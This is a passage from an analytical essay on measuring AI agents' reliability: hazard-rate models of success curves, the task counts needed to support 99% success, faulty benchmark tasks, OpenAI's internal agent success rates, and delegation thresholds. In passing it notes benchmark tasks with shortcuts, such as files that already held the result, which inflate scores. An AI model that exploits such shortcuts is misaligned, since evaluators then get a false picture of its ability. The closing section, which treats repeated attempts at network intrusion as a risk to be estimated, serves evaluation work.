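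The gaps widen because the models differ in how fast the failure rate falls as tasks get shorter. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% requires tasks ten times shorter under a constant hazard, 47 times shorter on the logistic curve with slope 0.6, and 110 times shorter on the Weibull curve with shape 0.49.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the constant-hazard curve as an explanation of METR's first results. Suppose that a task consists of equal steps, that each step takes a person u minutes, and that the AI system gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others. If it has to get every step right, its chance of completing a task with human time t is

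S(t) = q^(t/u)

At the 50% horizon h, this equals one half, so q^(1/u) is 2^(−1/h). Substituting that gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive material decays in the same way, and Ord therefore calls h the half-life of the AI system. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A system that completes half of all one-day tasks should complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both Monday and Tuesday. Setting S(t) to the desired rate p gives the other horizons:

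p-horizon = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. Each further nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten.

The step size u has dropped out, so only the total human time matters, however the task is divided. The model makes strong assumptions about why long tasks fail. It assumes that one wrong step ends the attempt, although a programmer or an AI agent can often run the code, notice a bug and fix it. It also assumes that steps fail independently and that a minute of work carries the same risk in every task, from beginning to end. Ord took the model's reasonable fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that the AI systems of early 2025 were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

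The constant hazard model fit the data only reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, while the model predicts 0.32. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error. He had not formally compared the model with METR's curve, but he called for such a comparison. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was only about 0.1. Some of the gap from the predicted ratio may come from METR's logistic fit, since the ratio rose to more than 0.2 when Barry removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes.

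### A chance of failure that changes

Gus Hamilton (2026) carried out such a comparison with the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, the shape k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's curve. If k is below 1, the hazard, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute after no failure so far, falls as the task goes on. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. The horizon formula becomes

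p-horizon = h × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k)

so a smaller k shortens the horizons above 50% and lengthens those below it.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI system in METR's data. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading systems and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every system. He pointed out that a better fit alone would have proved little, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as its special case.

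The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve both have two parameters, and they fit the data about equally well. Seven AI systems fitted the Weibull curve better and seven the logistic curve, and a joint analysis of all the systems slightly favoured the logistic. Hamilton's two curves give nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%. At the highest success rates he considered, the Weibull horizons were ten and then a hundred times shorter than the logistic ones. Ord gives the difference at 99% as a factor of 20. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

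More short tasks would help decide between the curves. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.83 and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 have the same steepness at a shared 50% horizon of 12 hours, but on one-minute tasks the first predicts that 0.4% of attempts fail and the second 1.3%. Telling them apart with the usual statistical confidence would take about 600 unrelated one-minute tasks, nearly three times the number in METR's whole suite. For failure rates around 0.01%, Hamilton estimates that the number would exceed 10,000 to 20,000. He adds that short tasks differ in kind from long ones, so even a clear result on short tasks might not apply to long ones.

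### Why a fitted shape does not reveal how tasks fail

The title of Ord's newer paper is a claim about what happens during a task, and the success curve cannot support it. Suppose an AI system has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. Its overall success rate is 50% at 12 hours, the same as for a single half-life of 12 hours. But at 48 hours it is 30% instead of 6%, because the system fails nearly all the harder tasks but still succeeds at more than half of the easier ones. The 99% horizon is also shorter, between six and seven minutes instead of ten. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to the averages would get a k below 1 and might conclude that the system becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord described this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

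Zhao proved that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less can be an average of constant-hazard curves, and so can any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but tasks differed in difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53. The fitted shape, k, is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks, so all of Hamilton's results are compatible with a hazard that rises during each task.

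Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. If each task has its own constant hazard, passing it in both of two runs is as likely as passing a task of the same kind that is twice as long once. In METR's data, leading AI systems mostly passed both runs more often than this comparison predicts. Zhao uses this as evidence for a rising hazard, but the evidence depended on the source of the human completion times.

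This comparison also relies on an assumption in Ord's derivation, that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where a program can check every step. Qwen3-8B, a small open AI system, worked through 100 chains eight times each. When the chains ended after 24 steps, it got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chains continued to 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in 573 runs. A second open system's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chains continued to 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for the other system. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its failure rate returned to about the level of a short task.

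Both AI systems were small and the task was artificial, but the result still shows that equal steps can carry different risks of failure. If steps are harder in longer tasks, the 99% horizon is longer relative to the 50% horizon than a constant hazard implies, while mixed difficulty makes it shorter. The success curve shows only the net effect of the two, and either effect may change as tasks shrink to a few seconds.

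### What it takes to measure 99% directly

The alternative to extrapolating is to run many tasks of one length and count the failures. If the true success rate were 99%, the chance of passing n independent tasks without a failure would be 0.99^n. This drops below 5% at n = 299. About 300 passes in a row are therefore the minimum that supports a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Any failure raises the number:

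| Success rate to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 tasks | 46 tasks | 61 tasks |
| 99% | 299 tasks | 473 tasks | 628 tasks |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 tasks | about 4,700 tasks | about 6,300 tasks |

An AI system needs a true success rate well above 99% to have a good chance of passing a test that requires 300 tasks without a failure. At a true rate of 99.5%, it would pass only 22% of the time, and at 99.9%, it would pass 74% of the time.

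In his note for METR, the time horizon paper's lead author gives the same figure, about 300 "highly diverse" tasks for each range of task lengths. METR's suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. He asks for diversity because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task that the AI system fails at in ordinary use. Repeated runs on the same tasks are no substitute for different tasks. Eight runs on each of 38 tasks make 304 runs, but success on all of them would be weak evidence that the system would succeed on a 39th task.

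Even a perfect score on a typical agent benchmark falls well short of this standard. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of AI system and scaffold on CORE-Bench v1.1, where the task is to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. One combination, built on Claude Opus 4.6, passed all 39 tasks, but the 95% interval for its success rate extends down to 91%. On a second set, with 19 tasks mostly from other scientific fields, two combinations scored 100%, with intervals that extend down to 83%.

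### Faulty tasks

A larger benchmark would not be enough if more than a small fraction of its tasks were faulty. Suppose that 2% of tasks have a broken environment or a wrong answer key, so that even correct work fails. A perfect AI system would then score 98% at every task length. According to the note for METR, the estimated 99% horizon of every system would therefore be zero, so errors need to be in far fewer than 1% of tasks.

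The same 2% error rate has little effect at the 50% point. On the logistic curve with slope 0.6, it shortens the 50% horizon by about 7% and the 80% horizon by 16%, and it eliminates the 99% horizon.

Real benchmarks often have error rates much higher than 2%. In the original CORE-Bench Hard, which had 45 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in individual tasks, including wrong answers in the key and unsolvable tasks. They also found that 20 tasks had shortcuts, such as a file that already contained the result, which raise scores instead of lowering them. Most of these problems had been hard to notice because weaker AI systems rarely got far enough to run into them.

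At high success rates there are few failures, so a reviewer can check them all by hand. If a system fails six of 300 tasks, the reviewer can examine those six and discard any caused by a flawed task. But checking only the failures biases the measured success rate upwards, because wrong work that the scoring program accepted still counts as a success. Nadgir and colleagues also used an AI tool to search the records of successful runs, and they warn that this will not find everything.

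### When no task is short enough

An AI system may also have a ceiling of its own. It might misread one request in 50, or stop early for no apparent reason, however easy the task. Adding such a ceiling c to the logistic curve gives

P = c / (1 + (t/h)^β)

As task length t approaches zero, the success probability P approaches the ceiling c instead of 100%. With c = 98%, the system has no 99% horizon, because it fails at least 2% of the time on even the shortest tasks. With c = 99.5%, a 99% horizon exists, but the ceiling shortens it. For β = 1 and h = 12 hours, the 99% horizon falls from 7.3 minutes to 3.6 minutes.

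An ordinary logistic fit has no parameter for failures on easy tasks, so these failures flatten the whole curve. Barry refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 without its failures on tasks under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon and slope from that refit imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes, some 13 times the 20 seconds implied by the actual results. Even four minutes does not match the altered data, in which the system never fails a task under 15 minutes.

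Barry's comparison for METR used a 99.5% ceiling, based loosely on research in which people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. Nobody knows the right ceiling for current AI systems. Even a perfect score on the 66 single-step tasks in METR's suite would rule out only ceilings below about 96%.

Retrying can raise a ceiling caused by random slips. If a system fails 2% of attempts at random and someone can recognise a failure, one retry reduces the failure rate to 0.04%. Retrying doesn't raise a ceiling caused by faulty tasks or by errors that nobody notices.

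### Measuring reliability directly

Researchers at Princeton have tried to measure reliability separately from the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry define it, and arrived at four dimensions with 12 measures between them:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, follow a similar course and use similar resources
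- robustness, or how much of its success rate the AI system keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions
- predictability, or whether the confidence that the system reports after a task matches what happened
- safety, or how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm that does

Overall reliability is the average of the first three, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because it would hide a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

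The two benchmarks are GAIA, with 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Among the 12 AI systems in Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, accuracy runs from 20% to 75%, but overall reliability only from 0.70 to 0.82. Among the dimensions of reliability, Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports clear gains in safety and in calibration, which is the match between average confidence and average success. Consistency and the ability to tell which particular tasks had gone wrong changed little.

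The scores for one recent system show what the average contains. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, its results on the two benchmarks were:

| | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A system that always stated its average success rate would score 0.77 on the first benchmark and 0.84 on the second, even though its confidence would give no information about any single task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 and 0.84, which is hardly better.

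Reliability on this scale has risen more slowly than accuracy, but the scale exaggerates the contrast. Robustness, which makes up a third of the average, was already close to its maximum and had little room to rise. The consistency measure also gives full marks for tasks a system always fails. For example, an older system might always pass 10% of tasks, always fail 70% and have an even chance on the remaining 20%, while a newer one always passes 65%, always fails 15% and has an even chance on 20%. Both score 0.8 for consistency. But after one success on a task, the older system has a 75% chance of repeating it and the newer one has a 93% chance, so a user would rightly call the newer system more dependable.

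Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI systems, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each on CORE-Bench v1.1, and the most accurate system was also the most consistent. This is partly arithmetic, because a system with an average success rate of 97% must score at least 0.88 for consistency, however its failures are distributed. Very high accuracy therefore ensures high consistency, and the Princeton result applies to systems that are still well below that accuracy.

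Predictability did not improve in the same way. The five systems passed 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none was better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. This matters for the 99% level because a system that could detect its failures could reach that level by flagging them for review. If a system succeeds 90% of the time and flags 90% of its failures and 10% of its successes, 98.8% of the work it does not flag is correct. If it flags work at random, the figure stays at 90%.

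Faulty tasks distort these measures too. Princeton University told NIST that errors in a benchmark can affect reliability scores more than accuracy, since a system that is rightly confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Even the cleaned τ-bench set is far too small to test for a 99% success rate, because passing all 26 tasks would support only a rate of at least 89%.

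### Whether the 99% horizon will follow the 50% horizon

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have. Some evidence supports this. Hamilton found no relation between the Weibull shape parameter k and the size of an AI system, and newer systems improved through a change in the other parameter, which lowers the hazard at all times. If k stays constant, every horizon grows at the same rate.

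Even if the 50% and 99% horizons grow at the same rate, the 99% horizon reaches any given length much later. With a constant hazard, the delay is about six doublings. Ord put this at about four years, using METR's original doubling time of seven months. With the 4.3 months estimated in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, it is a little over two years. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 lengthens the delay to about ten doublings, or three and a half years at 4.3 months per doubling.

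However, the parallel growth of the measured 50% and 80% horizons is weak evidence about the 99% horizon. Suppose that every AI system's success rate never exceeds 98% and that h doubles every few months. The 50% and 80% horizons would keep doubling together, but the 99% horizon would never exist. We would expect the observed trend with or without such a ceiling.

Putting METR's numbers into its formula does not give a rising 99% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons of 59 and 15 minutes imply a slope of about 1 and a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon 12 times as long, but its 99% horizon comes out at 20 seconds. These figures don't show that the newer system is less reliable on easy tasks, because they come from different versions of the suite and a few failures on short tasks can change the Opus estimate 13-fold. Using the same slope for all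 systems would make the 99% horizon rise in step with the 50% horizon, but the rise would come from that assumption rather than from the data. To find out whether high-reliability performance is improving, evaluators would have to give successive AI systems the same several hundred easy, carefully checked tasks and compare their failure rates.

### Whether people reach 99%

People also fall short of 99% on METR's tasks, succeeding in only about 95% of attempts even on the single-step ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that fixed success rates are not based on what people achieve, and that many readers wrongly assume people can do tasks of any length reliably. The objection is sound for comparisons between AI systems and people, since a system that fails 3% of the single-step tasks does no worse on them than the people METR timed.

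But METR's human results are a poor guide to how reliable people can be, because METR asked participants to finish as quickly as possible. Extrapolating from those results is also unreliable. Participants succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and with Hamilton's shape parameter of 0.37, their 99% horizon would be an absurd 0.06 seconds. The high end of the curve is therefore as untrustworthy for people as for AI systems.

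A success rate also counts failures the same way whether someone gives up on a task and says so or hands in wrong work believing it is right. Only the second kind of failure needs a checker to find it. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same tasks, let both check their work until they were confident in it, and count reported and unreported failures separately.

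## Success rates in real work compared with benchmark curves

Almost all the success rates so far come from tasks that someone wrote or chose as a test. OpenAI has also published rates for work that its own researchers gave to coding agents, and these are much lower than one would expect from the benchmark curves. In October 2026, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to the estimate Cotra gives, Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about 12 hours in METR's suite.

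### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI first measured success by having an AI agent judge whether researchers' requests had succeeded, according to *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company grouped the requests by the estimated time a person would need. It kept only tasks whose outcome it could establish and dropped any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

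Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can change the measured success rate substantially. If 400 of 1,000 tasks clearly succeed, 300 clearly fail and 300 are unclear, the reported rate is 57%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 70%. It is probably below 57%, because tasks with clear outcomes are often ones a program can check, and AI systems tend to do better at those than at work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update.

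A second report, which OpenAI published on 18 November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its rates for success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These four numbers are enough for a rough success curve in each month. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives:

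| Month | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 0.66 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months, which is close to the trend on METR's own suite. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. But the 80% result is fragile, since neither band has a success rate near 80%. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 32 minutes, twice the estimate, while the 50% horizon would have moved only from 2.2 to 2.4 hours.

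The type of work predicted the agents' success better than its length did. Between 1 August and 18 October, their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished AI models. The odds of success were about 11 times higher for monitoring. On the October curve, a task would have to be almost 40 times longer to lower the odds that much.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the remaining 75% of the serving-code tasks as failures, but agents may have finished some of them after a person stepped in. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks completed without help would imply that agents completed more than 70% with or without help. This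 is a loose estimate because the method changed between the two reports.

METR's agents get no help, so the 35% figure is the fairer one to compare with a benchmark. The comparison is still imperfect, because benchmark instructions have to be complete, while a researcher who can answer questions later may type one vague sentence. An intervention may correct an agent's mistake, but it may also supply a detail the researcher forgot or reflect a change of mind.

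### Work that passes the tests and fails the review

A scoring program checks less than a colleague who has to maintain the result. METR (2025) examined this difference on real tasks from software projects. It restored each project to its state before a human developer solved the problem and built a working development environment, so the agent could start at once, as a maintainer could. METR also considered whether the written issues were too brief or relied on private conversations between developers, and was confident that they contained all the essential information.

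METR found that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass automated tests. A change can pass and still lack documentation or tests for its new code, or ignore the project's conventions.

The effect on a horizon is easy to calculate if maintainers accept the same share m of passing changes at every task length, because m then acts as a ceiling on the success curve:

P = m / (1 + (t/h)^β)

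For an AI system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours by automatic scoring and a slope of 0.8, it gives:

| Share of passing changes accepted | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 90% | 9.1 hours | 54 minutes |
| 75% | 5 hours | none |
| 50% | none | none |

The AI system and its code are the same in every row, and only the definition of success differs. If maintainers reject half of the passing changes, the system has no 50% horizon. In practice, the share of passing changes they accept probably falls as tasks get longer, because reviewers have more to object to in a longer change. That would also make the curve steeper.

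The stricter definition of success would also lengthen the human times. METR's human times are how long people took to satisfy the same scoring programs, and those people would have needed longer to produce something a maintainer would accept. A two-hour task might become a three-hour task, which would offset part of the drop in the time horizon. Reviewers also send back people's work, so the AI's acceptance rate should be compared with the rate for human developers' first versions. A pass-or-fail curve also counts a rejected change as a complete failure, even if fixing it would take less time than starting from scratch.

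### The gap between benchmark and company horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, for matched AI systems, 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the 80% horizon in real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He also estimates that the best systems available on 1 September 2026 had a benchmark 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central figure for OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google. He concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

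Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and by 177 gives company horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The first is reasonably close to the 16 minutes extrapolated from OpenAI's October rates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is broadly consistent with a short horizon. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are being automated while people remain involved.

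The benchmark horizons are less certain. Naam estimated them by converting the systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no unit of time, rather than using horizons measured by METR. If both comparisons use the same company horizons, the ratios of 33 and 41 correspond to benchmark 80% horizons of 6.6 and 6.2 hours. These values are plausible. Press reports in November put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week. If that was its 50% horizon and its 80% horizon was four to ten times shorter, as it has been for earlier systems, its 80% horizon was between 4 and 10 hours.

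An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is much harder to support because it is close to the length of the longest task in METR's old suite. It also describes the best systems from any developer, while the company figures describe work done largely with that company's own systems. One of the objections Naam answers is that Anthropic may be far ahead. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore more credible.

At 50%, the gap is smaller. Forty hours on the benchmark against 2.2 hours inside OpenAI is a factor of 18.

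The gap may be partly due to a difference in how the hours are defined. METR's human times come from people new to the project, while the estimates for delegated work may assume someone faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex tool, counts the hours that "an experienced human" would need. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. If the same ratio applied here, a 2.2-hour task at OpenAI would count as 11 to 40 hours by METR's measure, and the whole gap at 50% could disappear. Nobody has measured the ratio for OpenAI's tasks, so this shows only that a difference in definition could be large enough to explain the gap.

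Errors in the record can enlarge the gap at 80% much more than at 50%. Suppose that the classifier mislabels 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes. A true rate of 50% still appears as 50%, but a true rate of 95% appears as 86%. Suppose also that one request in ten cannot succeed, because the data are missing or the idea was wrong to begin with. Impossible requests are another of the objections that Naam discusses. For the system in the table above, the two together have this effect:

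| Record | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, every request possible | 12 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 10% of outcomes mislabelled | 12 hours | 63 minutes |
| 10% of requests impossible | 9.1 hours | 54 minutes |
| Both | 9.1 hours | 8 minutes |

The 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 15 although the AI system has not changed. The combined effect is this large because only 90% of requests are possible and the classifier misses a tenth of the successes, so the recorded success rate cannot exceed 82%. The system has to succeed on 97% of the possible requests to reach a recorded 80%. Errors in the estimated human times flatten the curve further, as they do in METR's own data.

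Part of the gap is probably a real difference in performance. METR's tasks are self-contained and well defined, unlike much of a researcher's work. METR's lead author on the time horizon paper adds that developers train AI systems extensively on tasks that a program can grade, and any automatically graded benchmark resembles that training. He argues that to avoid overestimating performance in real work, a benchmark would need tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, which is hard to achieve.

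Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job that a company can hand over to an AI. His ratio of 33 does not measure how far benchmarks exaggerate, because it mixes a difference in performance with differences in timing, scoring and what people ask for. His claim that capability inside OpenAI is growing much more slowly than forecast also depends on using the 80% success level. OpenAI's own rates support this claim at that level, since the 80% horizon barely rose between March and October, but the 50% horizon implied by the same rates more than doubled.

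### Where human time predicts little

Horizons also differ between kinds of work that benchmarks do cover. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, and METR's lead author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These horizons are short because they measure tasks by how long people take. Recognising a button or picking up a cup takes a person almost no time, so a task full of such steps counts as short even if each step is hard for an AI system.

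A short horizon can still be a sound measurement as long as longer tasks in the same field are reliably harder, but in some fields they are not. When METR applied its method to questions about videos, human time had little relation to success, and METR doubted that the horizon was a sound measure there, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Similarly, OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, did not correlate with an AI system's success rate, even though price should be a fair proxy for hours of engineering. METR's lead author writes that he still does not know why. Part of the reason might be that prices also depend on urgency and on how well a client bargains.

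The broadest evidence comes from outside software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on more than 6,000 text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of the AI systems' performance. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the systems succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

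The starting level is far above METR's curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, so systems from mid-2024 should have failed most tasks of an hour and a half. But the improvement is slower than METR's. With a doubling time of 4.3 months and a slope of 0.8, a success rate of 60% would have risen to 91% in those 15 months.

Different standards of success explain some of this. Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates of 88 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue, but the standard is work of "minimally sufficient quality". A worker judging whether a draft memo is usable applies a different test from a program that runs code and rejects it for a single wrong value. The forecast also excludes tasks that involve more than text.

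Nguyen and Fithian note that human time predicted success poorly in this study too, which undermines any attempt to convert its results into a horizon. If the slope were 0.1, so that success hardly fell with length, a 60% success rate at an hour and a half would put the 50% horizon at about 86 hours, and a 70% rate would put it at more than 7,000 hours, or about three and a half working years. A gain of ten percentage points would look like an 83-fold increase in capability. Mertens and colleagues describe such gains as a rising tide, meaning steady improvement across many tasks at once, and find little evidence of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks. When success depends so weakly on task length, success rates at a few fixed lengths are more informative than a 50% horizon.

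Before publishing a time horizon for a new field, Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking how well human time predicts task difficulty for AI systems. The analyst estimates each task's difficulty from the systems' results and plots it against the logarithm of human time, with both measured in standard deviations. They compare the plot with a straight line that rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log time. At that slope, human time accounts for half of the variance in difficulty, and the rest is noise. METR's software tasks pass this test overall, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

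The check tests only whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether it does so equally well for short and long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian list three further assumptions: that the tasks represent real ones, that one ability and one difficulty describe the results well enough, and that human time is measured well and means the same thing from task to task. The comparison with OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt the first and third assumptions, and the 79% and 25% success rates on two kinds of research work give reason to doubt the second.

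### What people choose to delegate

Records of use cover only the tasks people chose to give an agent, a weakness that benchmarks avoid. Someone who has watched an agent fail at serving code may stop asking for it, or may delegate only the simplest parts. The 25% success rate then describes the tasks that researchers still thought worth trying. The rate across all the serving code that OpenAI needs could be higher or lower.

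The choice also changes over time. Since the start of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's time has risen nearly tenfold, as Johnston and colleagues found. OpenAI likewise reported that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by human time removes the effect of length but not of difficulty within a band. Suppose that two-to-four-hour requests are either routine or hard:

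| | Routine requests | Success | Hard requests | Success | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Autumn | 40% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 50% |

The agents improve by 20 percentage points on both kinds, but the overall rate stays the same because people respond by asking for harder things. The rate can also rise without any change in the agents, if researchers learn which requests work and stop making the others. When OpenAI published the rise from 23% to 46%, it cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned. That rise is therefore weaker evidence of growing ability than the same rise on a fixed set of tasks would be.

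Retries distort success rates in another way if each record covers a session rather than a task. A researcher whose agent fails may start new sessions with the same request until one works. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, every task eventually gets done, but only half of the sessions succeed. A task that needs several attempts is counted once for each attempt.

The repository tasks in METR's 2025 study are less affected by these choices, because a human developer had already solved each one, whether or not anyone would have given it to an agent. However, they leave out problems that people gave up on. A company could go further by drawing tasks at random from its backlog before anyone decides who should do them, and assigning each to both an agent and a member of staff. Reviewers could then judge the results without knowing which of the two had done the work, and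 the staff's failures would help show how many tasks were impossible.

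## Choosing a threshold when the stakes are high

Whether a success rate is high enough depends on how bad a failure is and how valuable a success is. Nguyen and Fithian use this trade-off to score horizons. For a chosen level q between 0 and 1, they assign a penalty of q to every failure on a task shorter than the q-horizon and 1 − q to every success on a longer one. Someone who delegated only the tasks below the horizon would incur the same penalties for delegated tasks that failed and for tasks they held back that would have succeeded.

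If the chance of success is p, delegating costs (1 − p)q on average, and not delegating costs p(1 − q). Delegating is cheaper when

(1 − p)q < p(1 − q)

Adding pq to both sides leaves q < p, so the rule is to delegate only when the chance of success exceeds q. If a failure loses an amount L and a success gains an amount G, then q is L/(L + G):

| Threshold q | Loss from a failure, relative to the gain from a success |
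|---|---|
| 50% | equal |
| 80% | 4 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 98% | 49 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

The 50% horizon is the right cut-off for someone who loses as much from a failure as they gain from a success. METR's lead author writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, which implies that a user loses at least 49 times as much from a failure on those tasks as they gain from a success.

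### One job, four ways of checking it

Suppose a two-hour job costs $200 when a person does it. Giving it to an AI system costs $10 in instructions and computing, and an unnoticed error costs $10,000. If someone notices the error, a person does the job instead, and the only loss is the money spent on the attempt and the check.

| Check | Cost of check | Gain from a success | Average loss from a failure | Threshold |
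|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test that catches every error | $10 | $180 | $20 | 10% |
| Reviewer who catches 99% of errors | $50 | $140 | $160 | 53% |
| Reviewer who catches 95% of errors | $50 | $140 | $560 | 80% |
| None | $0 | $190 | $10,010 | 98% |

An AI system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 passes about 75% of two-hour tasks. Delegating one of these tasks saves about $129 on average with the automatic test, but loses about $2,400 with no check. The 50% horizon is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether delegating will save money.

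Better checking can help more than a better AI system. With the reviewer who catches 95% of errors, the system falls just short of the 80% success rate it needs on two-hour jobs. To reach that rate at the same slope, its 50% horizon would have to grow from 12 hours to about 20. With a reviewer who catches 99%, delegation is worthwhile without any improvement to the system. With no check at all, the horizon would have to reach about 1,500 hours, though the curve may not be reliable at such high success rates.

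These calculations treat each job separately. If failures tend to happen together and a company can't absorb many at once, the threshold should be higher. The 75% is also an average over all two-hour tasks, so it may make sense for someone who can tell which jobs suit the AI system to delegate those and keep the rest.

### When one success is enough to do harm

The 50% point errs in the other direction when success is the danger. Someone who wants an AI system to break into a computer network can try again after a failure, and one success may be enough. If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

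1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of at least one harmful result in k attempts is pass@k, with the harmful result counted as a success. The system with the 12-hour horizon has a 22% chance of completing a 100-hour task in one attempt. With ten independent attempts, its chance of completing the task at least once rises to 92%. Even at 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 99% after 459.

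Independence matters enormously here. If the AI system either always or never succeeds against a given target, repeating the attempt achieves nothing. The beta-binomial model gives the cases in between. This table shows the chance of at least one success against a single target when the average success rate is 1%:

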